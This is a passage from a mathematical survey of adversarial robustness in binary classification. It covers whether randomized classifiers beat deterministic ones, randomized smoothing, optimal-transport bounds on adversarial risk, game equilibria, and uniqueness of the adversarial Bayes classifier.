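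Lucas and colleagues measured how repeated attempts affect randomized smoothing, a defense that adds random noise to several copies of an image and takes a majority vote over the predictions. They compared it with a deterministic version that uses the same noise every time. On CIFAR-10, the deterministic version's accuracy stayed constant as the number of attempts grew, while the randomized version's accuracy fell below it, even with the original method's 100 noisy copies per vote.

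Gnecco Heredia and colleagues acknowledge this kind of attack but study expected accuracy, which they describe as long-run average performance. This measure is reasonable for a spam filter if each misjudged message does about the same small amount of harm, but poor for a malware scanner that attackers can query as often as they like, because a single file that gets through may compromise the machine.

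## With two classes, can a deterministic classifier match every randomized one?

In the four-point example, the mixture of $f_1$ and $f_2$ was more robust than any linear classifier, but a deterministic classifier that was positive only on the wedge made no errors. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that with two classes, the learner can turn any randomized classifier into a deterministic one whose adversarial risk is no higher. The deterministic classifier may lie outside the learner's original hypothesis class, and it can take much more computation to run.

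### The threshold argument

With two classes, a randomized classifier is a single function $h$, where $h(x)$ is the probability that it labels $x$ positive. For each threshold $t$ between 0 and 1, let $h^t$ be the deterministic classifier that labels $x$ positive if $h(x)>t$ and negative otherwise. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues call the set of all these classifiers the threshold hypothesis set of $h$. The central fact is that

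$$R_\varepsilon(h)=\int_0^1 R_\varepsilon(h^t)\,dt .$$

To prove it, take one input at a time. Suppose first that $x$ is negative, and let $M$ be the supremum of $h$ over the points within ε of $x$. Under the worst attack, the randomized classifier errs with probability $M$. The adversary can fool $h^t$ exactly when some point $x'$ within ε of $x$ has $h(x')>t$, which means $t<M$. These thresholds make up a fraction $M$ of the interval from 0 to 1.

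If $x$ is positive, let $m$ be the infimum of $h$ over the same points. The randomized classifier errs with probability $1-m$. The adversary can fool $h^t$ if some point within reach has $h(x')\le t$. This is true for every $t>m$ and false for every $t<m$, so the share of thresholds at which the adversary succeeds is also $1-m$. Whether it succeeds at $t=m$ depends on whether $h$ reaches its infimum, but a single threshold does not affect the share.

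So at every input, the error probability of $h$ under attack equals the share of threshold classifiers that the adversary can fool there. Averaging over the data and exchanging the order of the two averages gives the identity. This argument gives equality in every case, whereas Gnecco Heredia and colleagues claim equality only if $h$ is continuous or takes finitely many values, and otherwise state that the left side is at least as large as the right.

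An average cannot be smaller than every number in it, so at least one threshold satisfies $R_\varepsilon(h^t)\le R_\varepsilon(h)$. The randomization gap is therefore zero if the learner may use any measurable classifier, although this does not show that any single classifier attains the lowest risk.

The identity is also a special case of the matching penny formula. If we draw $t$ uniformly from $[0,1]$ and apply $h^t$, we reproduce $h$, because $t$ falls below $h(x)$ with probability $h(x)$. The threshold classifiers $h^t$ have nested positive regions, and a nested family has no matching penny gap.

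### A worked case

In the three-point example, with negative inputs at 0 and positive inputs at −1 and 1, suppose the learner draws $f_1$ with probability 0.7 and $f_2$ with probability 0.3. Then $h$ is 0.7 to the left of −1/2, 0.3 to the right of 1/2, and 0 in between.

| Threshold $t$ | Region labelled positive | Share of thresholds | Adversarial risk of $h^t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Left of −1/2 and right of 1/2 | 0.3 | 1 |
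| From 0.3 to just below 0.7 | Left of −1/2 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.7 and above | None | 0.3 | 1/2 |

The mixture's risk is the average, 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.3 × 1/2 = 0.85. The last row shows the best available classifier, which labels everything negative.

### Where the proof needs two classes and no penalty

With two classes, a classifier that doesn't answer "positive" must answer "negative", so one threshold determines the labels of inputs from both classes. With three classes, we could still compare each label's probability with a threshold, but at some points several labels might pass, or none. A deterministic classifier has to give exactly one label at every point, and Gnecco Heredia and colleagues note that the theorem can fail with three classes.

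The proof also assumes that the adversary can move an input without penalty. Suppose a randomized classifier labels a negative input positive with probability 0.2, and the adversary can raise this to 0.8 by moving the input, at a penalty of 0.5. The adversary gets 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 by moving the input, which is more than the 0.2 it gets by leaving the input in place.

Against the threshold classifiers, the adversary can choose separately for each $t$. If $t$ is below 0.2, it leaves the input alone and gets 1. If $t$ is between 0.2 and 0.8, it moves the input and gets 0.5. Above 0.8, it gets nothing. The average is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5, compared with 0.3 against the randomized classifier, where the adversary incurs the penalty even when the draw makes the move pointless. Randomizing can therefore help in the penalized game without contradicting the threshold theorem.

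### Votes in place of mixtures

For a mixture, $h(x)$ is the total weight of the members that label $x$ positive. The replacement $h^t$ is a weighted vote that runs every member and labels $x$ positive if $h(x) > t$. For a mixture of $M$ classifiers, the average includes at most $2^M-1$ different weighted votes, and only $M$ if the weights are equal.

The learner has to choose the threshold carefully, because the usual majority rule, $t=1/2$, can do worse than the randomized classifier. In the worked case, it reproduces $f_1$ and has a risk of 1, compared with 0.85 for the mixture. The majority rule's risk is at most twice the randomized classifier's, because the adversary can fool it only at inputs where the randomized classifier errs with probability at least 1/2 under attack. By Markov's inequality, such inputs have a total probability of at most $2R_\varepsilon(h)$.

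A vote also tends to have a more complicated decision region than its members. With weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 and a threshold of 1/2, the vote is positive if the first member and at least one of the others are positive. If the members' positive regions are $A_1$, $A_2$ and $A_3$, the vote's region is $(A_1\cap A_2)\cup(A_1\cap A_3)$. The positive region of every weighted vote is a union of intersections of its members' regions, so a vote of linear classifiers can lie outside the linear family, as the wedge does.

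### Smoothing in place of input noise

A noise-injection classifier adds random noise either to the input or to the weights of a network and then applies a fixed deterministic rule. If $h_0$ is the original classifier and the noise $z$ goes into the input, then

$$h(x)=\Pr_z\big(h_0(x+z)=\text{positive}\big).$$

The replacement outputs "positive" if this probability exceeds $t$. With two classes and $t=1/2$, this is randomized smoothing in its exact form, which outputs the most probable label under noise. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues therefore describe the replacement as a slight generalization of smoothing. Their theorem guarantees that the replacement is at least as robust as the noisy classifier for some threshold, but that threshold need not be 1/2.

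In the Gaussian example (class means 1 and −1, budget 0.5), the classifier with its boundary at 0 has an adversarial risk of 30.9%. If the system adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 to every input, a negative input has mean −0.5 and variance 2 after the attack and the noise, and the risk rises to 36.2%. Smoothing with $t=1/2$ recovers the original boundary and risk of 30.9%.

### What the replacement costs

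A vote of $M$ similar networks takes about $M$ times as much computation as a mixture of them. Smoothing takes even more, because nobody can compute $h(x)$ exactly for a large network, so the system has to estimate it from many noisy copies of the input.

The theorem also doesn't provide a way to find the right threshold. The learner must estimate the adversarial risk for each candidate threshold, and each estimate requires a strong attack on a vote. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues point out that attacking a vote is a different optimization problem from attacking a mixture. They leave open how much complexity a learner must accept to get the lower risk.

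In return, the replacement is deterministic, so an attacker gains nothing by submitting the same input again. But a smoothing system that draws fresh noise for each estimate is still random, so an input near the threshold can get different answers on different attempts.

### Fixing the random draws in advance

Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, make such systems deterministic by drawing $k$ independent random seeds once, before deployment. The resulting classifier runs the original one with each seed on every input and outputs the majority label. They credit Levine and Feizi (2021) with an earlier solution for some cases.

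Their theorem assumes that the adversary chooses from a finite set $\mathcal{A}(x)$ of perturbed inputs. Let $r$ be the adversarial risk of the randomized classifier, and choose a margin η between 0 and 1/2 and a failure probability δ. With

$$k=\frac{100}{\eta^2}\,\log\frac{|\mathcal{A}(x)|}{\delta}$$

seeds, the majority vote has an adversarial risk of at most

$$\delta+\frac{2r}{1-2\eta}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of seeds.

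In the standard proof, an input is safe if the randomized classifier errs with probability below 1/2 − η under every permitted perturbation. By Markov's inequality, the other inputs have a total probability of at most $2r/(1-2\eta)$. For one perturbation of a safe input, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that the majority vote over $k$ seeds is wrong by $e^{-2k\eta^2}$. Multiplying this by the number of perturbations, $|\mathcal{A}(x)|$, bounds the probability that the vote is wrong on at least one of them, so $k$ has to grow only with the logarithm of $|\mathcal{A}(x)|$.

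Even so, the numbers are large for images. In a CIFAR-10 image, an attack that can change each of the 3,072 pixel values by up to 8 steps in either direction has as many as $17^{3072}$ options. With η = 0.25 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 14 million seeds. The constant 100 is larger than necessary, and the argument above works with about 70,000 seeds, but each seed requires another run of the network. If $r$ is 0.1, the guaranteed upper bound on risk is 0.41, about four times the risk of the randomized classifier.

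As η shrinks, this guarantee approaches $2r+\delta$, whereas the threshold theorem does not double $r$. For two classes, the learner can combine the methods by keeping the pre-drawn seeds but choosing the threshold. With the same number of seeds, the share of positive votes lies within η of $h$ at every permitted perturbation of almost all inputs, so some threshold on that share has a risk of at most $r+\eta+\delta$. The majority-vote argument, however, extends to any number of classes, because it requires only that the correct label receive more than half the votes.

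Ahmadi and colleagues apply the same idea to certification, where a randomized procedure estimates how far an input can move before its label changes. They fix the seeds and take the median of the estimates.

They also experimented on CIFAR-10 with a defense by Dong and Xu, in which part of a network's first layer consists of random filters. The original method draws new filters at each use. Ahmadi and colleagues instead fixed 11 sets of filters, trained a separate network with each, and took a majority vote. They compared this with a majority vote over 30 runs of the original method.

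| Accuracy | 11 networks, fixed filters | 30 runs, fresh filters |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 86.0% | 85.8% |
| Projected gradient descent | 63.0% | 62.5% |
| One-step gradient attack | 66.0% | 64.5% |
| AutoAttack | 67.0% | 65.9% |

Accuracy rose slightly when the filters were fixed, but this does not test the theorem, which concerns one trained classifier with different seeds. The new system had 11 separately trained networks, which alone could explain the improvement. The accuracies are also probably too high, because AutoAttack, a suite of attacks that is usually stronger than simple gradient methods, lowered them less than a single gradient step did.

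### Does the case for noise survive?

Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, argue for noise injection on the grounds that it limits how much damage an attack can do. They measure the change in a classifier's output by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If no perturbation within the budget changes the output distribution by more than κ, the error probability at any input can rise by at most κ, and so

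$$R_\varepsilon(h)\le R(h)+\kappa .$$

Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ achieves this for any base classifier and any number of classes. Two noisy inputs whose centres are at most ε apart in straight-line distance have a total variation distance of at most

$$\kappa=2\Phi\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\Big)-1,$$

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Applying a fixed classifier to them cannot increase the distance. On CIFAR-10, Pinot and colleagues report noisy networks with an accuracy above 0.82 without an attack and a guaranteed accuracy of 0.45 against $\ell_2$ perturbations of size 0.5. They acknowledge that the guarantees are insufficient for larger perturbations.

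The inequality compares a noisy classifier under attack with the same classifier without an attack, not with a deterministic classifier. The Gaussian example shows how much this distinction matters.

| Classifier | Error without attack | Error under attack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary at 0 | 15.9% | 30.9% | 15.0 points |
| Boundary at 0, with noise of standard deviation 1 | 24.0% | 36.2% | 12.2 points |

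The noise reduces the increase, which stays below the theoretical limit of 19.7 points, but it makes the classifier worse with or without an attack.

Noise can help a less regular classifier. Suppose all inputs are at 0 with a positive label, and the classifier is correct everywhere except in an interval of length 0.01 within the adversary's reach. Its adversarial risk is 1. With noise of standard deviation 1, the input lands in that interval with probability at most 0.4%, so the risk falls to 0.4% or less. Thresholding the noisy classifier's probability of a positive label at 1/2 gives a deterministic classifier that makes no errors, so its risk is 0. The benefit comes from averaging over nearby points, and the random draw adds nothing.

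Pinot and colleagues discuss this deterministic version and prove that the most probable label cannot change under attack if its probability exceeds the runner-up's by at least 2κ. Suppose κ = 0.2. An input that the noisy classifier gets right with probability 0.9 keeps its correct label after smoothing, while the noisy classifier could err on it with probability up to 0.3 under attack. An input that it gets right with probability 0.6 may become a certain error after smoothing, while the noisy classifier would err on it with probability at most 0.6. Smoothing at 1/2 is therefore better for confident predictions and can be worse for uncertain ones. With two classes, a well-chosen threshold guarantees that the gains at least offset the losses.

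Their second argument is about learning from limited data. They bound the difference between a noisy classifier's error on new inputs and its error on the training set by a quantity that grows with $\sqrt{NK/n}+\kappa$, where $n$ is the number of training inputs, $K$ the number of classes, and $N$ the number of balls of radius ε needed to cover the training inputs. The threshold theorem doesn't affect this argument, because it is about the true risk. But if the training inputs lie more than 2ε apart, each needs its own ball, so $N=n$ and the bound exceeds 1. Pinot and colleagues concede that the bound is uninformative when the budget is small and the inputs have many dimensions.

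With two classes, the remaining reasons to prefer a noisy classifier are practical. It needs one run per input, while its deterministic replacement needs many runs and a search for a threshold. The CIFAR-10 results involve ten classes, so the threshold theorem doesn't show that a deterministic version of those networks would do as well.

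## Is there a pure equilibrium when any binary classifier is allowed?

With two classes and no restriction on the classifier, the learner gains nothing by randomizing. A pure equilibrium also requires that some classifier attains the lowest risk and that an adversary who moves first can force that risk. Pydi and Jog proved both for data in Euclidean space, so the game has a pure equilibrium there.

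### The equilibrium theorem

Let $w_{-1}$ and $w_{+1}$ be the probabilities of the two labels. The learner chooses a region $A$ to label positive. The adversary replaces the class distributions $p_{-1}$ and $p_{+1}$ by $p'_{-1}$ and $p'_{+1}$, each from the ∞-Wasserstein ball of radius ε around the original. The payoff is the learner's error,

$$w_{-1}\,p'_{-1}(A)+w_{+1}\,p'_{+1}(A^c).$$

The learner's lowest possible error against a given pair is called the Bayes error of the pair. For distributions with densities it is

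$$B(p'_{-1},p'_{+1})=\int \min\big(w_{-1}p'_{-1}(x),\,w_{+1}p'_{+1}(x)\big)\,dx .$$

The theorem equates the lowest adversarial risk with the largest Bayes error the adversary can create:

$$\inf_A R_\varepsilon(A)=\sup_{p'_{-1},\,p'_{+1}}B(p'_{-1},p'_{+1}).$$

In Euclidean space, some region $A^*$ attains the left side, some pair of distributions attains the right side, and together they form a pure equilibrium. Every randomized classifier also has at least the equilibrium risk against the equilibrium attack.

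### Pairing inputs from the two classes

When the classes are equally likely, the value of the game can be described simply in terms of optimal transport, the theory of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) derived this description in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, and Pydi and Jog (2019) derived it independently in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*.

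If a negative input $x$ and a positive input $x'$ are at most 2ε apart, the adversary can move both to their midpoint. Any classifier gives the midpoint a single label, so it is vulnerable at one of the two inputs.

Now pair up the whole of both classes using a coupling γ of $p_{-1}$ and $p_{+1}$. Each pair within 2ε contributes at least one vulnerable input, so

$$R_\varepsilon(A)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,\gamma\big(d(x,x')\le 2\varepsilon\big)$$

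for every region $A$. The best lower bound comes from the coupling that leaves the fewest pairs more than 2ε apart. If a pair costs 1 when its members are more than 2ε apart and 0 otherwise, the lowest possible average cost is

$$D_\varepsilon(p_{-1},p_{+1})=\min_\gamma\,\gamma\big(d(x,x')>2\varepsilon\big).$$

To see that the learner can reach the bound, pick a set $S$ of positive inputs to protect and label everything within ε of $S$ positive. The inputs in $S$ are then safe. A negative input is vulnerable only if it lies within 2ε of $S$. Writing $S^{2\varepsilon}$ for the set of points within 2ε of $S$, the risk is at most

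$$\tfrac12\big[1-\big(p_{+1}(S)-p_{-1}(S^{2\varepsilon})\big)\big].$$

A theorem that Strassen proved in 1965 says that the supremum of $p_{+1}(S)-p_{-1}(S^{2\varepsilon})$ over all $S$ is exactly $D_\varepsilon$. The two bounds therefore meet:

$$\inf_A R_\varepsilon(A)=\tfrac12\big[1-D_\varepsilon(p_{-1},p_{+1})\big].$$

At ε = 0, $D_\varepsilon$ is the total variation distance and the formula gives the ordinary Bayes error.

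For example, let ε = 1 and suppose six equally likely inputs lie on a line, with negative ones at 0, 1 and 6 and positive ones at 2, 3 and 9. The adversary can move a negative and a positive input to the same point for three pairs: 0 with 2, 1 with 2, and 1 with 3. At most two of these pairs can be chosen without sharing an input, 0 with 2 and 1 with 3, so the lowest risk is 2/6. The adversary forces this risk by moving the first pair to 1 and the second to 2. The learner achieves it by accepting errors on the inputs at 1 and 2, for example by answering "positive" between 1.5 and 4.5 and above 7.5, and "negative" elsewhere.

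Bhagoji and colleagues note that for finite data the theorem is essentially the König–Egerváry theorem of graph theory. The graph has an edge between any two inputs of opposite labels that the adversary can make identical. The vulnerable inputs must include an endpoint of every edge, and the smallest such set has as many members as the largest set of disjoint edges.

Their version requires the two inputs to have a permitted perturbation in common, instead of being at most 2ε apart. The two conditions are equivalent if the space has the midpoint property, meaning that any two points have a third halfway between them. Euclidean space has this property under every norm, but a space of only two points at distance 1 lacks it. If ε = 1/2, the adversary cannot move either point, so a classifier that separates them makes no errors, yet the formula with 2ε gives a risk of 1/2. This example shows that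 Pydi and Jog state the formula too generally, because they don't require midpoints for it. They do require midpoints for their results about the game.

The adversary can also use midpoints to build an attack from the best coupling. It moves both points of every pair within 2ε of each other to their midpoint and leaves all other inputs in place. Pydi and Jog prove that the resulting distributions are at total variation distance $D_\varepsilon$, and that no two distributions, one from each ball, are closer. The Bayes error under this attack is therefore $\tfrac12(1-D_\varepsilon)$, which equals the lowest adversarial risk, so the duality gap is zero.

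### Classes of unequal size

If negative inputs are more common, some of them must remain unpaired. Let $T=w_{-1}/w_{+1}\ge1$. Pydi and Jog extend Strassen's theorem to distributions of different total mass and obtain

$$\inf_A R_\varepsilon(A)=w_{+1}\Big[1-\inf_{q\,\le\,T p_{-1}}D_\varepsilon(q,p_{+1})\Big].$$

Here $q$ is the probability distribution of the negative inputs to pair. The constraint $q\le Tp_{-1}$ ensures that the negative mass paired in any region does not exceed the mass available there.

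According to both formulas, the lowest adversarial risk is the largest amount of negative mass that can be paired with an equal amount of positive mass at distances of at most 2ε. If 90% of inputs are negative and both classes have the same distribution, every positive input can be paired with a negative one. The lowest risk is then 10% for every ε, and a classifier that always predicts "negative" attains it.

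### Capacities and robust tests

The transport argument gives the value of the game but does not guarantee that a best classifier exists. Pydi and Jog obtain one in Euclidean space from robust hypothesis testing, in which a statistician must decide which of two distributions produced an observation, knowing only that each distribution belongs to some set. In the adversarial game, those sets are the two ∞-Wasserstein balls.

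Let $v(A)=p_{-1}(A^{\oplus\varepsilon})$ be the largest probability that the adversary can place in $A$ by moving negative inputs. This function is a capacity: it grows with $A$ and is continuous under suitable limits but, unlike a probability, need not be additive. For example, if all negative inputs are at 0 and ε = 1, then {−1}, {1} and their union all have capacity 1.

The key property is that $v$ is 2-alternating:

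$$v(A\cup B)+v(A\cap B)\;\le\;v(A)+v(B).$$

An input can reach $A\cup B$ exactly when it can reach $A$ or $B$, so the expansion of the union is the union of the expansions. An input that can reach $A\cap B$ can reach both $A$ and $B$, so the expansion of the intersection lies inside the intersection of the expansions. The converse may fail, because reaching $A$ and reaching $B$ may need different moves. The inequality then follows from the usual rule for the probability of a union. The same holds for positive inputs and the region $A^c$.

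Huber and Strassen proved in 1973 that if both sets of distributions have 2-alternating capacities as their upper probabilities, there is a least favourable pair. The pair consists of one distribution from each set, and some optimal test between the two has its highest error probabilities at that pair. In the game, this test and this pair are best responses to each other, so they form an equilibrium.

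Huber and Strassen's pair is least favourable for every choice of class weights at once, which explains why the 2-alternating property matters. As negative inputs become more common, the learner's optimal positive region shrinks, and the 2-alternating inequality makes it possible to choose these regions so that each contains the next. Nested regions have no matching-pennies gap, so the adversary does not have to compromise between them. Huber and Strassen construct the pair so that each of these regions is also the learner's best response to it.

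Fan's minimax theorem, which Meunier and colleagues used, does not apply directly here because it requires the learner's set of strategies to be convex, and an average of two regions is not a region.

The results differ in which optima they guarantee.

| Result | Duality gap | Best attack exists | Best classifier exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pydi and Jog, Euclidean space | zero | yes | yes |
| Pydi and Jog, midpoint property, equal classes | zero | yes | not guaranteed |
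| Pydi and Jog, midpoint property, unequal classes | zero | not guaranteed | not guaranteed |

Pydi and Jog claim in their introduction that a pure equilibrium also exists for spaces with the midpoint property. In a remark, however, they acknowledge that their theorems guarantee only δ-approximate equilibria for the cases in the last two rows.

The result in the first row is guaranteed only for data with a density, because its classifier is a Lebesgue set. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2023) proves the same equality for any data distribution in Euclidean space and shows that a Borel classifier and a pair of attacked distributions attain it.

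### Two Gaussians

The earlier example has equally likely classes, means of −1 and 1, standard deviation 1 and ε = 0.5. The threshold at 0 has an error of 0.159 without an attack and 0.309 under attack. The transport formula confirms that 0.309 is the lowest possible adversarial risk.

Bhagoji and colleagues use a coupling called "translate and pair in place". It shifts the negative inputs right by 0.5 and the positive inputs left by 0.5, moving the means to −0.5 and 0.5. It then pairs negative and positive mass at the same point wherever the shifted curves overlap. The two inputs in each pair were originally exactly 1 apart, which is 2ε. The overlap is $2Q(0.5)=0.617$, where $Q(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$. So 61.7% of each class is paired, and any classifier has an adversarial risk of at least half of this, or 0.309. The threshold at 0 has exactly this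 risk, so both the coupling and the threshold are optimal.

The same calculation works for every budget up to 1, where the two shifted curves coincide.

| ε | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest adversarial risk | 0.159 | 0.227 | 0.309 | 0.401 | 0.500 |

When the classes are equally likely, the threshold at 0 is optimal both with and without an attack, so the learner loses no accuracy on unperturbed data by being robust. This changes when 75% of the inputs are negative. The best threshold on unperturbed data is then $\tfrac12\ln 3\approx0.549$. The worst attack is still the inward shift, but the best threshold against it is $\ln 3\approx1.099$.

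| Threshold | Error without attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.549 | 12.7% | 24.0% |
| 1.099 | 14.8% | 22.3% |

In several dimensions, Bhagoji and colleagues prove that a linear classifier is optimal among all measurable ones if the classes are equally likely Gaussians with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ. The adversary's best attack again shifts each class by a constant vector. The lowest risk is $Q(\alpha)$ with

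$$\alpha=\min_{\|z\|\le\varepsilon}\sqrt{(\mu-z)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\mu-z)} .$$

If Σ is the identity and the budget is in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the adversary can reduce every coordinate of μ by ε, which erases any feature whose mean is below ε. Suppose there are two features with class means ±1 and ±0.4, and ε = 0.5. The best classifier on unperturbed data uses both features, while the most robust one ignores the second.

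| Features used | Error without attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 14.1% | 33.5% |
| First only | 15.9% | 30.9% |

The second feature is informative, but relying on it lets the adversary do more damage than the feature is worth.

### Why this does not contradict the non-existence theorem

The threshold at 0 and the inward shift together form the equilibrium that Pinot and colleagues set aside as trivial. Their theorem and Pydi and Jog's are both correct because an adversary without a penalty has many best responses to the same classifier, and only some of them give the learner no reason to change it.

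*A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, by Natalie Frank, gives two conditions that together characterize an equilibrium:

1. The attack turns every vulnerable input into an error.
2. At almost every point of the attacked distribution, the classifier gives the more probable label.

The first condition makes the attack a best response to the classifier, and the second makes the classifier a best response to the attack. Three attacks on the threshold at 0 meet the first condition.

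| Attack | Inputs moved | Error of the threshold at 0 | Error of the learner's best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move only correctly labelled inputs within 0.5 of the boundary | 15.0% | 30.9% | 6.7% |
| Move paired inputs to their midpoints | 61.7% | 30.9% | 30.9% |
| Move every input by 0.5 | 100% | 30.9% | 30.9% |

The first attack fails the second condition because it separates the labels near 0. In the other two, the extra moves cause no additional errors against the threshold at 0. They mix the misclassified inputs with inputs of the other class, so no other rule does better. Any penalty for moving inputs makes the adversary strictly prefer the first attack, and the equilibrium disappears.

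The equilibrium is useful even though an adversary who moves inputs for free is fairly described as "trivial". It proves that the threshold at 0 is optimal and limits what a penalty can change. The midpoint attack has a mass penalty of 0.617λ, compared with 0.15λ for the lowest-penalty attack, so the duality gap of the penalized game is at most 0.47λ. This is roughly half the bound that follows from moving every input.

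The penalty removes the equilibrium in deterministic classifiers of the form $\operatorname{sgn} g$, but the penalized game still has an exact equilibrium if the learner may randomize. García Trillos and colleagues prove that a saddle point exists for a wide range of attack costs if classifiers may output probabilities. The cost must be symmetric, lower semicontinuous and zero for leaving an input in place, and moves of bounded cost must stay within a compact region. Both penalties of Pinot and colleagues, combined with the budget, meet these conditions in Euclidean space.

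### Does a most robust classifier always exist?

Without an adversary, the best classifier, called the Bayes classifier, picks the more probable label at each point. An adversarial Bayes classifier is a deterministic classifier with the lowest adversarial risk among all measurable ones. Its labels can't be chosen separately at each point, because the label at one point affects the risk of every input within ε of it.

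Existence is not obvious either. A sequence of regions need not converge to a region, so we cannot simply take the limit of regions whose risks approach the infimum. For example, alternating stripes of width $1/n$ average out to a probability of 1/2 everywhere as $n$ grows.

With two classes, the threshold argument avoids this problem. García Trillos and colleagues proved that some classifier $h$, which may output probabilities, attains the lowest risk $R^*$. The risks of its threshold classifiers average to $R^*$ and none can be below $R^*$, so almost every threshold gives an optimal deterministic classifier. Their theorem covers any space in which bounded sets have compact closure, including Euclidean space.

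Earlier proofs used other methods. Frank and Niles-Weed credit existence results to Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2021), to Pydi and Jog, and to Bungert, García Trillos and Murray.

Bungert, García Trillos and Murray rewrite the adversarial risk as the ordinary risk plus a penalty on the length of the decision boundary. Under attack, the learner's additional errors come from inputs that it labels correctly but that lie within reach of the other side. Dividing their probability by ε gives

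$$\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon(A)=\frac1\varepsilon\Big[w_{-1}\,p_{-1}\big(A^{\oplus\varepsilon}\setminus A\big)+w_{+1}\,p_{+1}\big((A^c)^{\oplus\varepsilon}\setminus A^c\big)\Big],$$

$$R_\varepsilon(A)=R(A)+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon(A).$$

For a smooth boundary and continuous densities, $\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon(A)$ approaches the length of the boundary (or its area, in higher dimensions), weighted by the density of the data along it, as ε goes to 0. For the Gaussian threshold at 0, $\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon(A)$ is 0.300 at ε = 0.5 and 0.254 at ε = 0.1, and it tends to 0.242, the density of the data at 0. A learner who minimizes adversarial risk therefore balances ordinary errors against the length of the boundary and the density of the data along it.

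On a line, this removes short isolated intervals. If an isolated interval labelled positive has length at most 2ε, the adversary can move any positive input inside it past one of the ends, so the label protects none of them. Relabelling the interval negative therefore cannot raise the adversarial risk, and it may protect nearby negative inputs. Frank proves that, for data on a line with densities, every adversarial Bayes classifier is equivalent, in a sense defined below, to one whose positive and negative intervals are all longer than 2ε.

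If the densities are continuous, the ends of these intervals also satisfy a balance condition. Where the label changes from negative to positive at a point $a$,

$$w_{+1}\,p_{+1}(a+\varepsilon)=w_{-1}\,p_{-1}(a-\varepsilon).$$

Moving the boundary slightly to the right exposes positive inputs near $a+\varepsilon$ and protects negative inputs near $a-\varepsilon$. At an optimum the two effects cancel, so one can find the optimal classifiers by solving this equation and its mirror image, then comparing the risks of the few resulting candidates.

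### What uniqueness means under attack

Two classifiers that disagree only on a set of inputs with probability zero are ordinarily treated as the same, but they can perform differently under attack. If the data have a density, changing the label a classifier assigns to a single point leaves its ordinary risk unchanged but can make every input within ε of that point vulnerable.

Frank calls two adversarial Bayes classifiers equivalent up to degeneracy if every Borel region between their intersection and their union is also an adversarial Bayes classifier. The points where they disagree can then have either label, in any pattern. The adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy if every two such classifiers are equivalent in this sense.

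For example, suppose negative inputs have density 1/5 between −1/4 and 1/4, and positive inputs have density 3/5 on the rest of the interval from −1 to 1. Let ε be between 1/8 and 1/4. Answering "positive" everywhere is optimal and has a risk of 10%, the probability of the negative class. The learner can also relabel any part of the interval from −1/4 + ε to 1/4 − ε as negative without changing the risk, because no positive input can be moved into the interior of this interval and every negative input can still leave it. There are therefore infinitely many optimal classifiers, but they are all equivalent.

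They still differ on unperturbed data. At ε = 1/8, relabelling the whole interval lowers the ordinary error from 10% to 5%. (The paper gives the saving as $\tfrac25(1-4\varepsilon)$, or 20 percentage points at this budget, which exceeds the probability of the entire negative class. The densities imply $\tfrac1{10}(1-4\varepsilon)$.)

Uniqueness truly fails in a second example, where inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 1 and are positive with probability 1/4 to the left of 0 and 3/4 to the right. Without an attack, the only optimal classifier has its threshold at 0. Under attack, every threshold $y$ between −ε and ε has the same risk, $\tfrac14+\tfrac34\varepsilon$, and is optimal as long as ε is at most 1/3. Shifting the threshold protects inputs of one class and exposes an equal number from the other. These classifiers are not equivalent, because a classifier that alternated in stripes between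 two of the thresholds would expose both classes. Their error without an attack is $\tfrac14+\tfrac14|y|$, so a learner who cares about error both with and without an attack should choose 0.

The table shows how uniqueness depends on the budget in four of Frank's examples. In the third, the weighted densities on the interval from −1 to 1 are $(1+x)/6$ for the negative class and $(1-x)/3$ for the positive class.

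| Data | Budgets for which the optimum is unique up to degeneracy |
|---|---|
| Negative block surrounded by positive inputs | all ε > 0 |
| Gaussians with means −1 and 1, equal classes | ε < 1 |
| Two sloping densities | all ε > 0 except $\sqrt{3/2}-1\approx0.225$ |
| Even spread with a jump at 0 | none |

In the third row, a single threshold is optimal for small budgets, with a risk of $\tfrac29(1+\varepsilon)^2$. When this risk exceeds 1/3, answering "positive" everywhere is optimal instead. Both are optimal only when it equals 1/3. In the Gaussian case, "always positive" and "always negative" both have the lowest possible risk of 1/2 for ε ≥ 1.

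In a zero-sum game, any optimal strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any optimal strategy of the other. All adversarial Bayes classifiers are therefore best responses to the same worst-case attack. They can disagree only where that attack makes the two labels equally likely, or at points that no attacked input reaches. Frank proves that for data with a density and ε > 0, the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy exactly when some worst-case attack produces such ties with probability zero.

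For the Gaussians at ε = 0.5, moving every input creates a tie only at 0, so the optimum is unique. The midpoint attack creates ties everywhere from −0.5 to 0.5, which is why the criterion requires only one attack without such ties. In the example with the jump at 0 and a budget of at most 1/3, shifting the classes towards each other gives both labels the same weighted density, 3/8, at every point between −ε and ε. Every worst-case attack creates such ties in this example, because a whole range of thresholds is optimal.

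Most of these results concern data on a line, and Frank leaves open a fuller account of uniqueness in higher dimensions. According to *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, it is also an open problem to determine in general which well-behaved distributions have a unique optimum. Uniqueness determines whether training with a convex loss can succeed.

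## What equilibria arise for linear and locally linear classifiers?

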